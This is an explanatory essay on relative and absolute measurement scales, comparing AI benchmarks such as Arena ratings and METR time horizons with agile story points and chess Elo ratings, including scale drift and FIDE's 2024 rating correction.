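# Relative and absolute scales for measuring AI task difficulty and autonomy

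## What makes a scale relative or absolute

AI evaluations turn a model's behaviour into a number, which needs a unit. Some evaluators get the unit by comparing models or tasks with one another. Others take it from outside the comparison, usually from the time a skilled person needs for the same work. The choice makes little difference within one month's results, but it matters when someone compares figures from different years.

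Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in early 2026, has been measured on both a relative and an absolute scale. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026), a website where people vote between two models' answers, gave it a rating of 1,503 and ranked it seventh among 427 models. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, which means METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate.

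Someone reading these figures in late 2028 will learn very little from seventh place without the list of the other 426 models. The rating will still predict how often voters prefer this model's answers to those of a model rated 1,400, provided that Arena has kept the scale steady and voters still want the same things. The 12-hour figure will still describe an amount of human work, but the reader will need to know whose work it was and on which tasks.

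A relative scale, such as a ranking or a comparison-based rating, shows only how a task or model compares with the others being measured. An absolute scale ties its numbers to something outside the comparison, such as hours of human work. The meaning of a number can change on either kind of scale.

### Order, intervals and ratios

Scales also differ in how much arithmetic their numbers support. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how far their numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

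Someone who can tell only which of two objects is hotter can still number ten objects from coldest to hottest, which produces an ordinal scale of temperature. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, so the numbers show only which objects are hotter than others.

Celsius is an interval scale. Its zero is a convention, but equal differences stand for equal changes in temperature. The rise from 20 to 30 degrees is half the rise from 100 to 120, and it is still half in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 36). Comparisons between temperature changes are therefore sound, but claims that one temperature is a multiple of another are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains why 60°C is not twice as hot as 30°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, so the ratio is no longer two. The Kelvin scale starts from a true zero, which makes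 it a ratio scale. Its values may be rescaled only by multiplying them all by a constant, so claims about multiples hold. In kelvins, 60°C is about 10% above 30°C.

Ranks can show that one AI model is better than another, but not by how much. In Arena's November list, 7 points separate first place from second, while third and fourth have the same rating, 1,512. Ratings let us compare the gaps between models, so we can say that a model has improved by as much again. Measurements in hours let us say "twice as much", since a 12-hour task takes twice as long as a 6-hour task.

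Doubling a model's time horizon doubles the human time it represents, but does not show that the model is twice as capable. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a trustworthy vertical axis. Lewis notes that a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 on a school mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than one who scores 4. He applies the same reasoning to METR's figures, which put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to horizon, the improvement between these two versions would exceed all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis reasonably treats this as a reason to reject that assumption.

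Stevens later reserved the word "absolute" for scales that cannot be altered at all, such as counts and probabilities. Hours are not absolute in this sense, because they can be converted to minutes. Arguments about AI evaluation use the word more loosely, for scales tied to something outside the items being compared.

### One equation for games and tests

Chess ratings, votes between chatbots and school examinations look like different businesses, but the statistics underneath are nearly identical. In each, the chance of success depends on the difference between two quantities:

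P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

In item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers, this is the simplest member. In a game, the opponent's strength takes the place of difficulty. The Elo rating, a number that chess officials update for each player after games, has the same form with a different base and a divisor:

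P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The formula is easier to read in odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The odds equal 10^(rating gap / 400). A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning (chess counts a draw as half a win). A gap of 200 points gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, or 76%, and a gap of 100 gives 64%. Only the gap matters, so the odds are the same for 1,900 against 1,500 as for 2,900 against 2,500. The 24-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Arena's top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is small, and Gemini 4 Carbon should win about 53 of every 100 votes between them.

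The Bradley-Terry model, which fits one strength per competitor to all the results at once, uses the same equation as Elo but without taking logarithms of the strengths. A competitor with strength 10 has a 10 / (10 + 1) chance of beating one with strength 1, again 91%. Lewis notes that these strengths form a true ratio scale. Doubling a competitor's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent and adds about 120 points on the Elo scale.

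So the type of a scale and its tie to the outside world are separate matters, and all the combinations occur.

| Number | Scale type | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Place in a ranking | Ordinal | The other entrants |
| Elo rating | Interval | Chances against other rated players |
| Bradley-Terry strength | Ratio | Odds against other competitors |
| Degrees Celsius | Interval | Physical states, such as freezing water |
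| Human time for a task | Ratio | Hours of work by a stated group of people |

Lewis also has a more basic objection than the choice of units. The equal intervals depend on the assumption that one curve, the logistic, describes success on every task. If we assume only that abler models succeed more often, the results give an order but no distances. This matters little in chess, where strength means winning games, but the objection has more force for AI models, whose tests are a proxy for something else.

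### The missing zero and the missing unit

Even if we assume a logistic curve, the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Only the difference between ability and difficulty enters the equation, so adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty changes no predictions. A model of ability 2 has a 73% chance of success on a task of difficulty 1. If we relabel these values 102 and 101, the chance is still 73%, so we can't determine which pair is right from any amount of test results.

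The size of the unit is just as free. Put a slope, a, into the equation:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 1, an ability of 2 and a difficulty of 1 give a 73% chance of success. If both are multiplied by ten and the slope is cut to 0.1, the chance is still 73%, because the slope times the difference is still 1. The 400 in Elo's formula sets the scale in the same way, so doubling every chess rating and replacing 400 with 800 would leave every prediction unchanged.

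Anyone who builds a relative scale has to choose its zero point and unit by convention. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests and models on one scale by setting the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The choice is harmless, but the resulting numbers look more informative than they are. The Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of this work. According to Lewis, it first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a value of about 2.7 and now gives it 150, because its makers changed the convention.

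If every task has the same slope, the slope only sets the unit of the scale. In practice, slopes differ between tasks. A task's slope is called its discrimination, and it measures how sharply success on the task rises with ability. Suppose a model's ability exactly matches a task's difficulty, and the model then improves by one unit. Its chance of success rises from 50% to 62% if the task's discrimination is 0.5, and to 88% if it is 2. Rescaling cannot remove this difference, because it multiplies every slope by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged.

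When tasks differ in discrimination, which of two tasks is harder can depend on the model attempting them. Suppose task A has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and task B has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. A weak model, of ability −1, succeeds at A 38% of the time and at B 5% of the time, so it finds A easier. A strong model, of ability 2, succeeds at A 73% of the time and at B 95% of the time, so it finds B easier. Unequal discrimination also removes the main attraction of the simple equation, which was that a unit of ability improves the odds of success by the same factor on every task.

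Lewis gives a sporting example in which it is impossible to separate discrimination from ability using the results alone. The stronger player wins at tennis more reliably than the stronger team wins at football. This may be because a tennis match discriminates better between levels of ability, or because elite tennis players differ more in ability than top football teams do. Both explanations fit the results, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

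### Anchors, linking and drift

The zero and the unit are easy to set once but hard to keep fixed as new models and tests replace old ones. Scale makers usually keep them fixed with an anchor, which is a task, model or player whose value they hold constant so that the rest of the scale keeps its meaning. Ho and colleagues use WinoGrande as their anchor. An anchor task is one that testers keep unchanged in successive versions of a test so that they can compare the results.

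Anchoring a relative scale does not make it absolute. If WinoGrande is set to zero, a model's value is its distance from WinoGrande, which is meaningful only to someone who knows how hard WinoGrande is. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a capability of around 2.6 means on their scale.

Linking uses shared tasks or test-takers to put two tests on one scale. Suppose an old test places model B at 1 and model C at 2. A new test, scaled on its own, places B at 0, C at 0.5 and a newer model, D, at 1.5. The gap between B and C is 1 on the old scale and 0.5 on the new, so we double the new values, then add 1 to return B and C to their old values. This puts D at 4 on the old scale, although it never took the old test. One shared model would have fixed the zero but not the unit. The method also assumes that B and C have not changed and that both tests depend on the same ability,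 and an error in either assumption carries over to D's value. Such links are needed in practice. In November 2026, METR introduced tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported.

Drift is a change over time in what a given number on a scale means. It is easy to confuse with a change in the comparison group. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena's text ranking in March 2026 with a rating of 1,502, according to Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* (2026). MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) still listed it first on 8 April, in a version labelled "Thinking". By late November, the version labelled "High" was seventh, at 1,503. If those labels cover roughly the same system, the model fell six places because stronger rivals had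 arrived, while its rating barely changed.

Ranks depend on which new models arrive and on how companies time their releases. Lewis imagines a company that has developed one much better model. Releasing it in a single step would advance the top of the ranking by one place, while splitting the same improvement into 100 releases would make progress look much faster.

A model's rating can stay steady even if the scale drifts, so comparing pairs of unchanged models is a better check. If unchanged models 100 points apart used to split their contests 64 to 36 and now split them 70 to 30, the unit has changed. If every old model has gained 50 points but the odds between them are the same, the zero has moved. Adding new models doesn't necessarily change the unit or the zero.

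Absolute scales also drift. In March 2026 METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The models had not become worse, but a 12-hour horizon reported before the correction did not mean the same thing as one reported after it. The choice of people matters more, because the time skilled work takes depends on who does it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between individuals would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

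### Difficulty and autonomy

People often read a horizon of 12 hours as a statement that the model can work alone for 12 hours. That reading runs together how hard the work is, how long the agent runs, and how little supervision it gets. (An agent is an AI model with tools that takes many steps towards a goal.)

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a task that takes an expert two hours in well under one. METR also counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a harder task, because many people could split the work.

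Running time is a poor measure of difficulty because an agent can score well on it by being slow. The forum commenter tdko remarked that anyone can get 30 hours of continuous work out of a model by throttling its output. A long run may reflect a hard problem, a slow server, or an agent repeating the same steps.

A task's difficulty does not determine how closely a person supervises the agent. An agent may finish a very hard task in 20 minutes while an engineer approves each command, and another may sort files unattended all weekend. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) warns against handing over every task shorter than a model's horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and the headline figure uses 50%. Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if the agent needs half as many interventions, its failures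 will probably be more complicated, and each may take a person longer to repair. METR also acknowledges that none of its tasks involved back-and-forth with a human, and says they supply no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with a manager's regular feedback.

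## Story points and velocity in software teams

Many software teams rate the difficulty of their work in story points, a relative scale that its users have argued about for more than twenty years. A story is a short description of something a user should be able to do, such as see all of their race times, and developers give it points by comparing it with other stories. These teams follow agile methods and plan in cycles of one to four weeks, called iterations. A team's velocity is the number of points it completes in one iteration.

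### From ideal days to points

Story points began as estimates in days. Ron Jeffries, a founder of the agile method Extreme Programming, recalls that his teams first estimated in "ideal days", the time a pair of programmers would need if everyone left them alone. An ideal day's work usually took about three real days. This confused the people paying for the work, so the teams dropped the word "days" and spoke of points, though a three-point story still meant about nine days.

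James Shore's *Pair-Hours vs. Points* describes the same change on his own projects. People asked why six programmers had done only 30 hours of work in three weeks, and the team renamed its unit to avoid the question. The developers still thought in ideal hours, which Shore now calls dishonest, so these early points were still an absolute scale.

Other teams changed the method as well as the name. Martin Fowler (2013) writes in *Story Point* that many early teams struggled to estimate usefully in hours, even ideal hours, and did better when they sized stories against each other. They gave each new story the same number as a story of similar size that they had already estimated.

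The first story has nothing to be compared with, so its number is arbitrary. Mike Cohn, in *Agile Estimating and Planning*, suggests calling one of the smallest stories a 1 or a medium-sized one a 5. Developers then compare each story with several others. A 5 should look a little bigger than a known 3 and a little smaller than a known 8. Cohn allows only a few values, such as 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, because nobody can tell a 66-point story from a 67-point one. He still wants points to be proportional to work, so a 2 should be twice as much work as a 1.

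### How velocity turns points into dates

A team that finishes three 5-point stories in an iteration has a velocity of 15. Cohn prefers to give no credit for unfinished stories. If 100 points of work remain and the team completes 11 per two-week iteration, it needs 9.1 iterations, which rounds up to 10, or 20 weeks. *Yesterdays Weather* (Fowler, 2004) gives the rule behind this forecast, which is to plan as much work for this iteration as the team did in the last one.

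The forecast divides the remaining points by velocity, which cancels the unit, so it works even if nobody knows how much work a point represents. Cohn imagines a painter who has to price a house from a floor plan with no dimensions. The painter gives each small bedroom 5 points and the main bedroom, which is twice as big, 10. If every room turns out to have four times the expected area, the painter completes fewer points per week, but the point estimates don't need to change.

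Cohn's main argument against estimating in days is that the estimate depends on who does the work. Two runners can agree that one trail is half as long as another, but if the fast runner calls the shorter one a six-minute trail and the slow runner calls it a ten-minute trail, both are right. *Agile Estimation*, a guide from Cohn's training company, Mountain Goat Software, gives the example of a senior developer and a newer one whose honest estimates for the same work are a day and a week. A compromise of three days is of no use to either. The guide adds that managers tend to treat estimates in hours or days as promises.

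### A team that becomes twice as fast

Suppose a team finishes ten similar stories per iteration, each worth 4 points, so its velocity is 40. A year later, it finishes twenty such stories per iteration. Its new velocity depends on how many points it now gives each one.

| Case | Stories finished | Points per story | Velocity | Forecast for 100 more stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 4 | 40 | 10 iterations |
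| Twice as fast, points tied to old stories | 20 | 4 | 80 | 5 iterations |
| Twice as fast, points re-judged by present effort | 20 | 2 | 40 | 5 iterations |
| No faster, managers reward velocity | 10 | 8 | 80 | 10 iterations |

All four forecasts are correct because in each case the team scores its finished and remaining work the same way. But velocity does not reliably measure changes in output. It stays at 40 for one team that has doubled its output and doubles for another that has not improved.

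Meijer's *Size does matter! Be careful to use velocity as measure for improvement* describes both ways of scoring a faster team and finds either good enough for planning. Only points tied to fixed reference stories can show improvement, but Meijer reports that about every other team he has seen estimates effort instead. Cohn's definition has also moved toward effort. His book calls points "a pure measure of size", while his company's guide, last updated in August 2026, calls them relative estimates of effort.

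If story points are purely relative, a team that becomes twice as fast at everything has no reason to change its estimates, because the ratios between stories' completion times stay the same. The estimates fall only if developers tie a point to a fixed amount of time, such as half a day.

Three separate causes can change what a point means.

The reference for story points can drift because developers tend to compare a new story with last month's stories, which they had compared with those of the month before. Suppose each month's stories contain 5% less work per point than the previous month's. After 14 months, a 4-point story contains about half the work it used to, and velocity has roughly doubled even though nobody is working faster or deliberately inflating estimates.

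The reference can stay the same while the people using it change. Cohn describes a programmer who is learning a new language and estimates a small application at five ideal days. Months later, the same programmer estimates an identical application at one ideal day and completes five of them in a week. Velocity is five ideal days in both weeks.

Hindsight can also change how a developer assigns points, which can make the forecast wrong. In another of Cohn's examples, a developer has fifty 1-point stories and expects to finish ten per iteration, but finishes five. If the developer then decides that those five were worth 2 points each, velocity becomes 10, and the remaining 45 points seem to need 4.5 iterations. They will need nine, because the developer re-estimated the finished stories but not the remaining ones. Cohn therefore advises teams to re-estimate only when a story's size has changed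 relative to the others.

On the Mountain Goat Software website, Cohn warns that developers who are judged by points will round up whenever they hesitate between a 2 and a 3. A team that always did so would get 50% more points for those stories without writing any more code. Jeffries is more concerned that teams under pressure to deliver more will skimp on tests and code quality, and that the resulting defects will slow them down.

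A team cannot tell from velocity alone which of these causes is at work or whether it has really improved. Someone has to look at the stories, for instance by checking whether the kind of work that earned 4 points last year still earns 4.

### Why two velocities cannot be compared

Each team picks its own first story and the number of points to give it, so each team has its own unit. Jeffries describes two teams estimating what seems to be the same story, one at 2 points and the other at 6. If both finish ten such stories, their velocities are 20 and 60. The teams also differ in skills and surroundings, so the same story may be a different job for each.

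Percentage growth in velocity can be compared across teams whose points differ in size, but only if each team's points stay the same size over time. Otherwise, a team that gives more and more points to the same work will appear to improve fastest.

Jeffries wants to drop story points, partly because he thinks many managers cannot resist comparing teams once the numbers exist. He writes that if he did invent story points, "I'm sorry now".

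### Experiments on relative estimates

Advocates of points often say that people are better at relative than absolute estimation. Cohn's book cites research for this, but Agile Alliance's *Relative Estimation*, a glossary entry from an association that promotes these methods, finds that the cited studies do not support the claim. In one study, five managers estimated project costs more accurately than a formula did. Another, by Lederer and Prasad, never uses the words "relative" or "absolute". It does report that estimates were more accurate where companies used them in evaluating staff. This is consistent with the warnings about pressure, because rewarding high velocity gives teams a reason to inflate their estimates, while rewarding accuracy does not.

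Magne Jørgensen's *Relative Estimation of Software Development Effort* reports four randomised experiments with software professionals in Ukraine, Vietnam and Thailand. In the first, 69 developers read specifications for two systems, a research database that had taken more than 200 hours to build and a party sign-up page that had taken fewer than 20. Half estimated how many fewer hours the page would need than the database, and their median answer was 40 hours. The other half estimated how many more hours the database would need than the page, and their median was 80 hours. The true difference was at least 180 hours. The wording also affected the developers' next estimate, which was for the database alone. The first group's median was 64 hours and the second group's was 150.

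Jørgensen explains the asymmetry with a theory by the psychologist Amos Tversky. When people compare something with a reference, they go through its features and overlook those that only the reference has. A large reference has many such features, so it seems closer to the small task than it is.

In the second experiment, 35 developers estimated two systems of about equal size one after the other. They gave the second system a higher estimate, by a median of 66 hours in one order and 70 in the other. The third experiment used the same systems but asked 34 other developers to estimate one as a percentage of the other, and the bias reversed. One group put system D at 78% of system C, and the other put C at 70% of D. Jørgensen suspects that a question about percentages leads people to expect an answer below 100.

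The fourth experiment tested story points directly. Jørgensen trained 62 developers in the method and gave them a small story and a much larger one. Those who used the small story as their reference, at 10 points, gave the large one a median of 23 points, or 2.3 times as many. Those who used the large story as their reference, also at 10 points, gave the small one 3 points, which makes the large one 3.3 times as big. According to the original developer's records, the true ratio was at least 3.

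This is a more serious problem than an arbitrary unit. The two groups disagree about the ratio between the stories, so multiplying every score by a constant would not reconcile them. A team that starts from a tiny story will probably score its large ones too low, so its velocity will drop when it reaches them. Jørgensen advises against small reference stories, and his unpublished repeat with 21 professionals in Poland suggested that a medium one distorts least. Cohn also prefers to start from a medium story, though for other reasons.

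The last two experiments provide weaker evidence than the first two (one-sided p-values of 0.07 and 0.06, against 0.005 and 0.01). All the participants worked quickly, with 20 to 30 minutes per estimate, and knew they would never have to build the systems. Prizes for accuracy made little difference when Jørgensen repeated the first design with 45 students. He expects the biases to shrink or disappear when people know both tasks well, as they often do in an established team.

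In *Relative estimates of software development effort*, Jørgensen and Escott (2022) randomly assigned 102 professional developers to estimate the same tasks in either story points or hours. The estimates in points were less accurate and took longer to produce, even among developers with long experience using them.

In their second experiment, twenty developers each completed the same five programming tasks, and the researchers compared how much effort each task took relative to the others. The ratios varied widely between developers, especially among the least productive. Cohn's runners can agree that one trail is twice as long as another because the distance is the same for both runners. Programming tasks have no such shared length, so a task that takes one developer twice as much effort as another task may take a different developer four times as much.

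### Remedies and what they cost

A team can keep its point scale from drifting by saving old stories with their original points as references. Cohn recommends this when a large group splits up to estimate. Everyone first scores 10 to 20 stories together, and each smaller group then uses them as its baseline, much as examiners reuse questions to link two school tests.

Even with old stories kept for comparison, developers' judgment can change. They have to score the size of a job while ignoring how easy it has become for them, and Meijer considers size one of the hardest things to determine in software. A painter can measure a wall, but the nearest equivalent for most software teams is function point analysis, a formal way of measuring how much a program does, which few developers know. The old stories also go out of date. Cohn accepts that points must change when a new framework provides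 ready-made code that removes part of the work. A framework will shrink some stories far more than others, so no single correction can update them all.

The Scaled Agile Framework, a method for coordinating many teams, gives them all a common unit by tying the story point to an ideal day, so that several teams building one product can make a joint forecast. Galen (2019), in *Reference Stories & Story Points*, agrees that forecasting across teams is almost impossible without some shared baseline, but objects that forced normalisation destroys what is particular to each team's estimates. Tying points to days also brings back the problem that a team's estimates shift as the team itself changes. If a point is a day of the team's own work, velocity mostly counts the days worked, so a team that doubles its output will score about the same as before.

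Some teams go back to estimating in time. *Agile Estimating* (2012), a practitioner's blog post, defends ideal days as more natural to think in and more meaningful to people outside the team. Jørgensen and Escott's results support that choice on both accuracy and speed. However, using days revives the old argument about whose days to count, and the estimates become outdated as developers improve. A fresh estimate in days is easy to interpret when setting a delivery date, but it fails as a record of whether the team is getting better, in the same way as re-judged points.

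Jeffries would rather not estimate at all. He splits stories until each needs only one acceptance test (a check that the feature does what the customer wanted) and ideally takes less than a day. A team can then count finished stories, which Fowler thinks works as well as points. But story sizes can drift too, and Cohn warns that teams will also change their behaviour if managers judge them by how many items they finish.

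## Chess ratings and the use of fixed opponents

Chess ratings come from the results of games rather than from judgment, which developers rely on to size a user story, but the ratings have still drifted. Researchers can check that drift in ways that software teams can't, because a computer can grade the moves and an old chess program can play at the same strength for decades.

### How points change hands

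After each game, the Elo system updates a player's rating by this rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score)

A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The expected score is calculated from the rating gap with a logistic equation that is also used for school tests. K limits how far one game can move a rating. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, sets K at 20 for most players rated below 2,400, 10 for those who have reached 2,400, and 40 for newcomers and most players under 18.

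Suppose Ana, rated 1,800, loses to Ben, rated 1,600, and both have a K of 20. FIDE's table gives Ana an expected score of 0.76 and Ben 0.24. Ben gains 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points, and Ana loses 15.2. If Ana had won, she would have gained 4.8 points and Ben would have lost 4.8. Over many such games, Ana's rating would stay about the same if she scored 76%.

When both players have the same K, one gains exactly what the other loses, so the total number of points in the pool stays the same. If ten players rated 1,500 all take lessons and improve equally, their ratings will all stay around 1,500.

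Now suppose an eleventh player joins who is just as good as the other ten but starts at 1,200. The newcomer wins points until all eleven are level, at about 1,473. The original ten have each lost about 27 points without playing any worse, which is called deflation. A newcomer who started at 1,800 would have inflated their ratings by the same amount. Ratings also deflate when a player enters at 1,200, improves to 2,000 and retires, because the 800 points won from other players leave the pool.

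FIDE's high K for juniors partly makes up for this. If Ben were a junior with a K of 40, he would gain 30.4 points from the win and Ana would still lose only 15.2, so the pool would gain 15.2. But Sonas (2024) points out in *Compression and Calculation Improvements* that juniors mostly play other juniors, and those games add no points even when both players are improving. Chess Scotland deals with this by giving both players points when two juniors with equal ratings draw.

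Playing even one underrated opponent can leave a player with a lower rating than they should have. *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (Regan, 2023) describes Velpula Sarayu, who entered a Spanish tournament with a rating of 1,845, which was badly out of date after the pandemic. Regan estimated the player's real strength at 2,398. By that estimate, each master who faced Sarayu ended up with a rating about 5 points lower than if Sarayu had been rated accurately, whatever the result.

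Officials can also move ratings by changing the rules. FIDE's 400-point rule treats any larger rating gap as 400 points, so a favourite's expected score never exceeds 92%. In January 2022 FIDE let players benefit from the rule only once per tournament, and *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system* (Smerdon, 2023) counts about 24,000 players who lost points as a result. FIDE reversed that change in 2024, but in October 2025 it dropped the rule for players rated above 2,650. In *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025), Sonas calculates that a grandmaster who makes a typical score of 12.5 out of 13 against very weak opponents would gain about 5 points if rated just below 2,650 but lose about 5 if rated just above it.

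### The 2024 correction

Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, compared five years of results with the scores the ratings predicted. Favourites with a 200-point advantage should have scored 76% but scored 68%. Players rated near 1,000 should have scored 8% against opponents near 1,400 but scored 19%. Between ratings of 1,000 and 2,000, the real differences in strength were only about 60% as large as the published ratings implied. A rating point no longer represented the same difference in strength, and the problem had been growing for more than a decade.

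Sonas mainly blames the way FIDE calculated first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, some newcomers started too low and others too high, and their effects on the pool roughly cancelled out. Later, far more newcomers started too low than too high. The most common first ratings were between 1,000 and 1,199, and newcomers in that range gained the most points in their first 15 games. The established players who lost points to them became slightly underrated and took points from their next opponents, so the deflation spread upwards.

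As further evidence, Sonas notes that the number of players rated 2,200 or more has stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 since 2010, while the rest of the list has grown enormously. This is weaker evidence than the game results, because Regan, Macieja and Haworth had already predicted in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that the number would level off near 22,250, using a model of population growth that needed no drift in ratings.

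On 1 March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2,000 by this formula:

new rating = old rating + 0.40 × (2,000 − old rating)

FIDE raised the ratings of players below 2,000, moving a player on 1,000 to 1,400 and a player on 1,500 to 1,700, without changing the order of the rankings. Chess.com's *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players* reports that the change affected about 350,000 players, or 85% of the total, and left close to 70,000 above 2,000 unchanged. A 200-point gap between two players below 2,000 became 120 points. At that gap, FIDE's table predicts that the higher-rated player will score 66%, which is close to what favourites had actually been scoring at the old gap of 200.

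Compressing the ratings did not address the cause, so FIDE also changed how players enter the rating system. It now adds two imaginary draws against 1,800-rated opponents to each newcomer's results, which pulls extreme first ratings towards the middle, and it raised the minimum rating from 1,000 to 1,400. When Sonas simulated all of these changes as if they had begun in January 2022, they removed about two-thirds of the gap between predicted and actual scores. Most of the rest remained because the compression formula did not change ratings above 2,000.

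The pool may still be deflating. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) found that the average rating fell by about a point a month between March 2024 and June 2025. However, about 3,500 players joined each month, and weak newcomers lower the average even if every rating is correct. More troubling, the article found that a FIDE rating of 1,800 represents different strengths in Denmark and Sri Lanka when measured against a separate rating system. Points spread only through games, so the rating scales of groups that rarely play each other can diverge.

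### Grading the moves instead of the results

Sonas could tell from game results alone that the rating unit had stretched, because rating gaps no longer predicted scores. If every rating shifts by the same amount, the gaps and predictions stay the same, so detecting the shift requires evidence from outside the pool of rated players.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions, to measure players' skill from the moves they chose. The engine, Rybka 3, scored up to 50 possible moves in each position by searching to a depth of 13 half-moves. Regan and Haworth measured how much worse the player's move was than the best one. They then fitted two numbers for players at each rating, one for how well they told good moves from slightly inferior ones and one for how consistently they avoided poor moves. Neither number depends on who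 won or on the opponent's rating.

The analysis covers more than 6,000 games from three periods, in which both players had ratings close to the same multiple of 100. It excludes the first eight moves of each game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. The table shows how often players played the engine's first-choice move.

| Rating | 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
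| 2,600 | 53.0% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| 2,500 | 52.5% | 53.8% | 53.1% |
| 2,400 | 51.7% | 51.9% | 51.8% |
| 2,300 | 50.0% | 50.3% | 50.3% |

Players rated 2,500 in the 1970s matched the engine's moves slightly less often than players with the same rating in the 2000s. If ratings had inflated, the earlier players would have been stronger and would have matched it more often. The evidence from the average size of players' errors is more mixed, since it rose a little between the 1970s and the 2000s at 2,500 but fell at 2,400. Regan and Haworth conclude that there was "little or no" inflation and, if anything, some deflation.

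Many chess players believed that ratings had inflated, partly because "inflation" has two meanings. Regan, Macieja and Haworth point out that Anatoly Karpov led the world in 1981 with a rating of 2,695, whereas 45 players had 2,700 or more by the time of their paper. A rating of 2,700 therefore indicated a lower rank than before, but not less skill, because the newer players made moves at least as good. Those players could learn from computer databases, but the researchers graded only the moves, regardless of where the knowledge behind them came from.

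The 2011 study fitted only averages, without confidence intervals, and its 1970s games covered only ratings from 2,300 to 2,600. By one estimate, Rybka at that depth played at about 2,650 to 2,700, no better than the best players it was used to grade. Players also get no credit under this method for setting their opponents difficult problems. *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, by Haworth, Biswas and Regan, later listed the absence of rating inflation among several counter-intuitive findings that needed more investigation.

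Engine analysis of moves has since supported Sonas's account of lower ratings. Regan counted how often players chose one of the engine's top three moves while giving up no more than half a pawn. Plotted against rating, these frequencies form a straight line above 2,000 but bend away from it below. Extending the line downwards suggests that players rated 1,000 should have been rated about 1,335. Sonas had arrived at 1,400 without analysing moves. In later course notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+*, Regan found the corrected scale "in good order" by January 2025, after signs of overcorrection in late 2024. He added that some players are too weak for a minimum rating of 1,400.

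Regan would go further and use engine grades to reset everyone's rating. A reader objected that only games between humans should decide human ratings, and Regan answered that the engine would supply only the starting values. The engine would then partly define the scale. Regan used Rybka 3 in 2011 and Stockfish 16 in 2023, and by Regan's figures the top programs agree on the best move only 75–80% of the time. Grades from different engines therefore can't be compared directly.

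### Programs that never change

People make poor anchors for a rating scale because they learn, age and retire. A chess program with the same version, settings and hardware will play as well in twenty years as it does today, and the same is true of a language model's performance if its weights are saved. If one newcomer scores 64% against a fixed opponent now and another scores 64% against the same opponent in 2046, they are equally strong against that opponent.

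The Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, has rated programs in this way since the 1980s. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) draws on 162,991 games by 435 computers. Games against old machines can place new ones on the list, but games between computers can't show how the list compares with human ratings. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, the association lowered the whole list by about 70 points in 1989 and another 100 in 2000, when its top ratings had become too high relative to human ratings.

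Subtracting a constant from every rating shifts the scale's zero point but doesn't change the size of its unit. Shortly before the second cut, Tomic (2000) argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that the list exaggerated the differences between programs, rating the top ones too high and the bottom ones too low. Tomic attributed this to the programs having much the same strengths, such as short-range tactics. Suppose two programs would be rated 2,600 and 2,000 against humans, but the list rates them 2,700 and 1,900. Subtracting 100 points from both corrects the stronger program's rating but leaves the weaker one's 200 points too low.

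The Computer Go Server (CGOS) lets programs for the board game Go play each other and rates them. Its operators anchor the scale by fixing the rating of one old program, GNU Go 3.7.10, at 1,800. They also fix its settings and use the 32-bit version because the 64-bit one has faults. Go programs have improved far more than this anchor can measure.

A program 800 points stronger than GNU Go should win about 99% of their games and has a 37% chance of winning 100 in a row. For a program 1,200 points stronger, that chance is 90%. A perfect score therefore shows that a program is much stronger than GNU Go but gives little indication of how much. In its regulations, FIDE calls the rating gap after a perfect score "indeterminate" and enters a notional 800 points. By 2021 CGOS had programs rated above 4,000, which should lose to GNU Go about once in several hundred thousand games. At that level, a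 few crashes would affect the rating more than any difference in skill.

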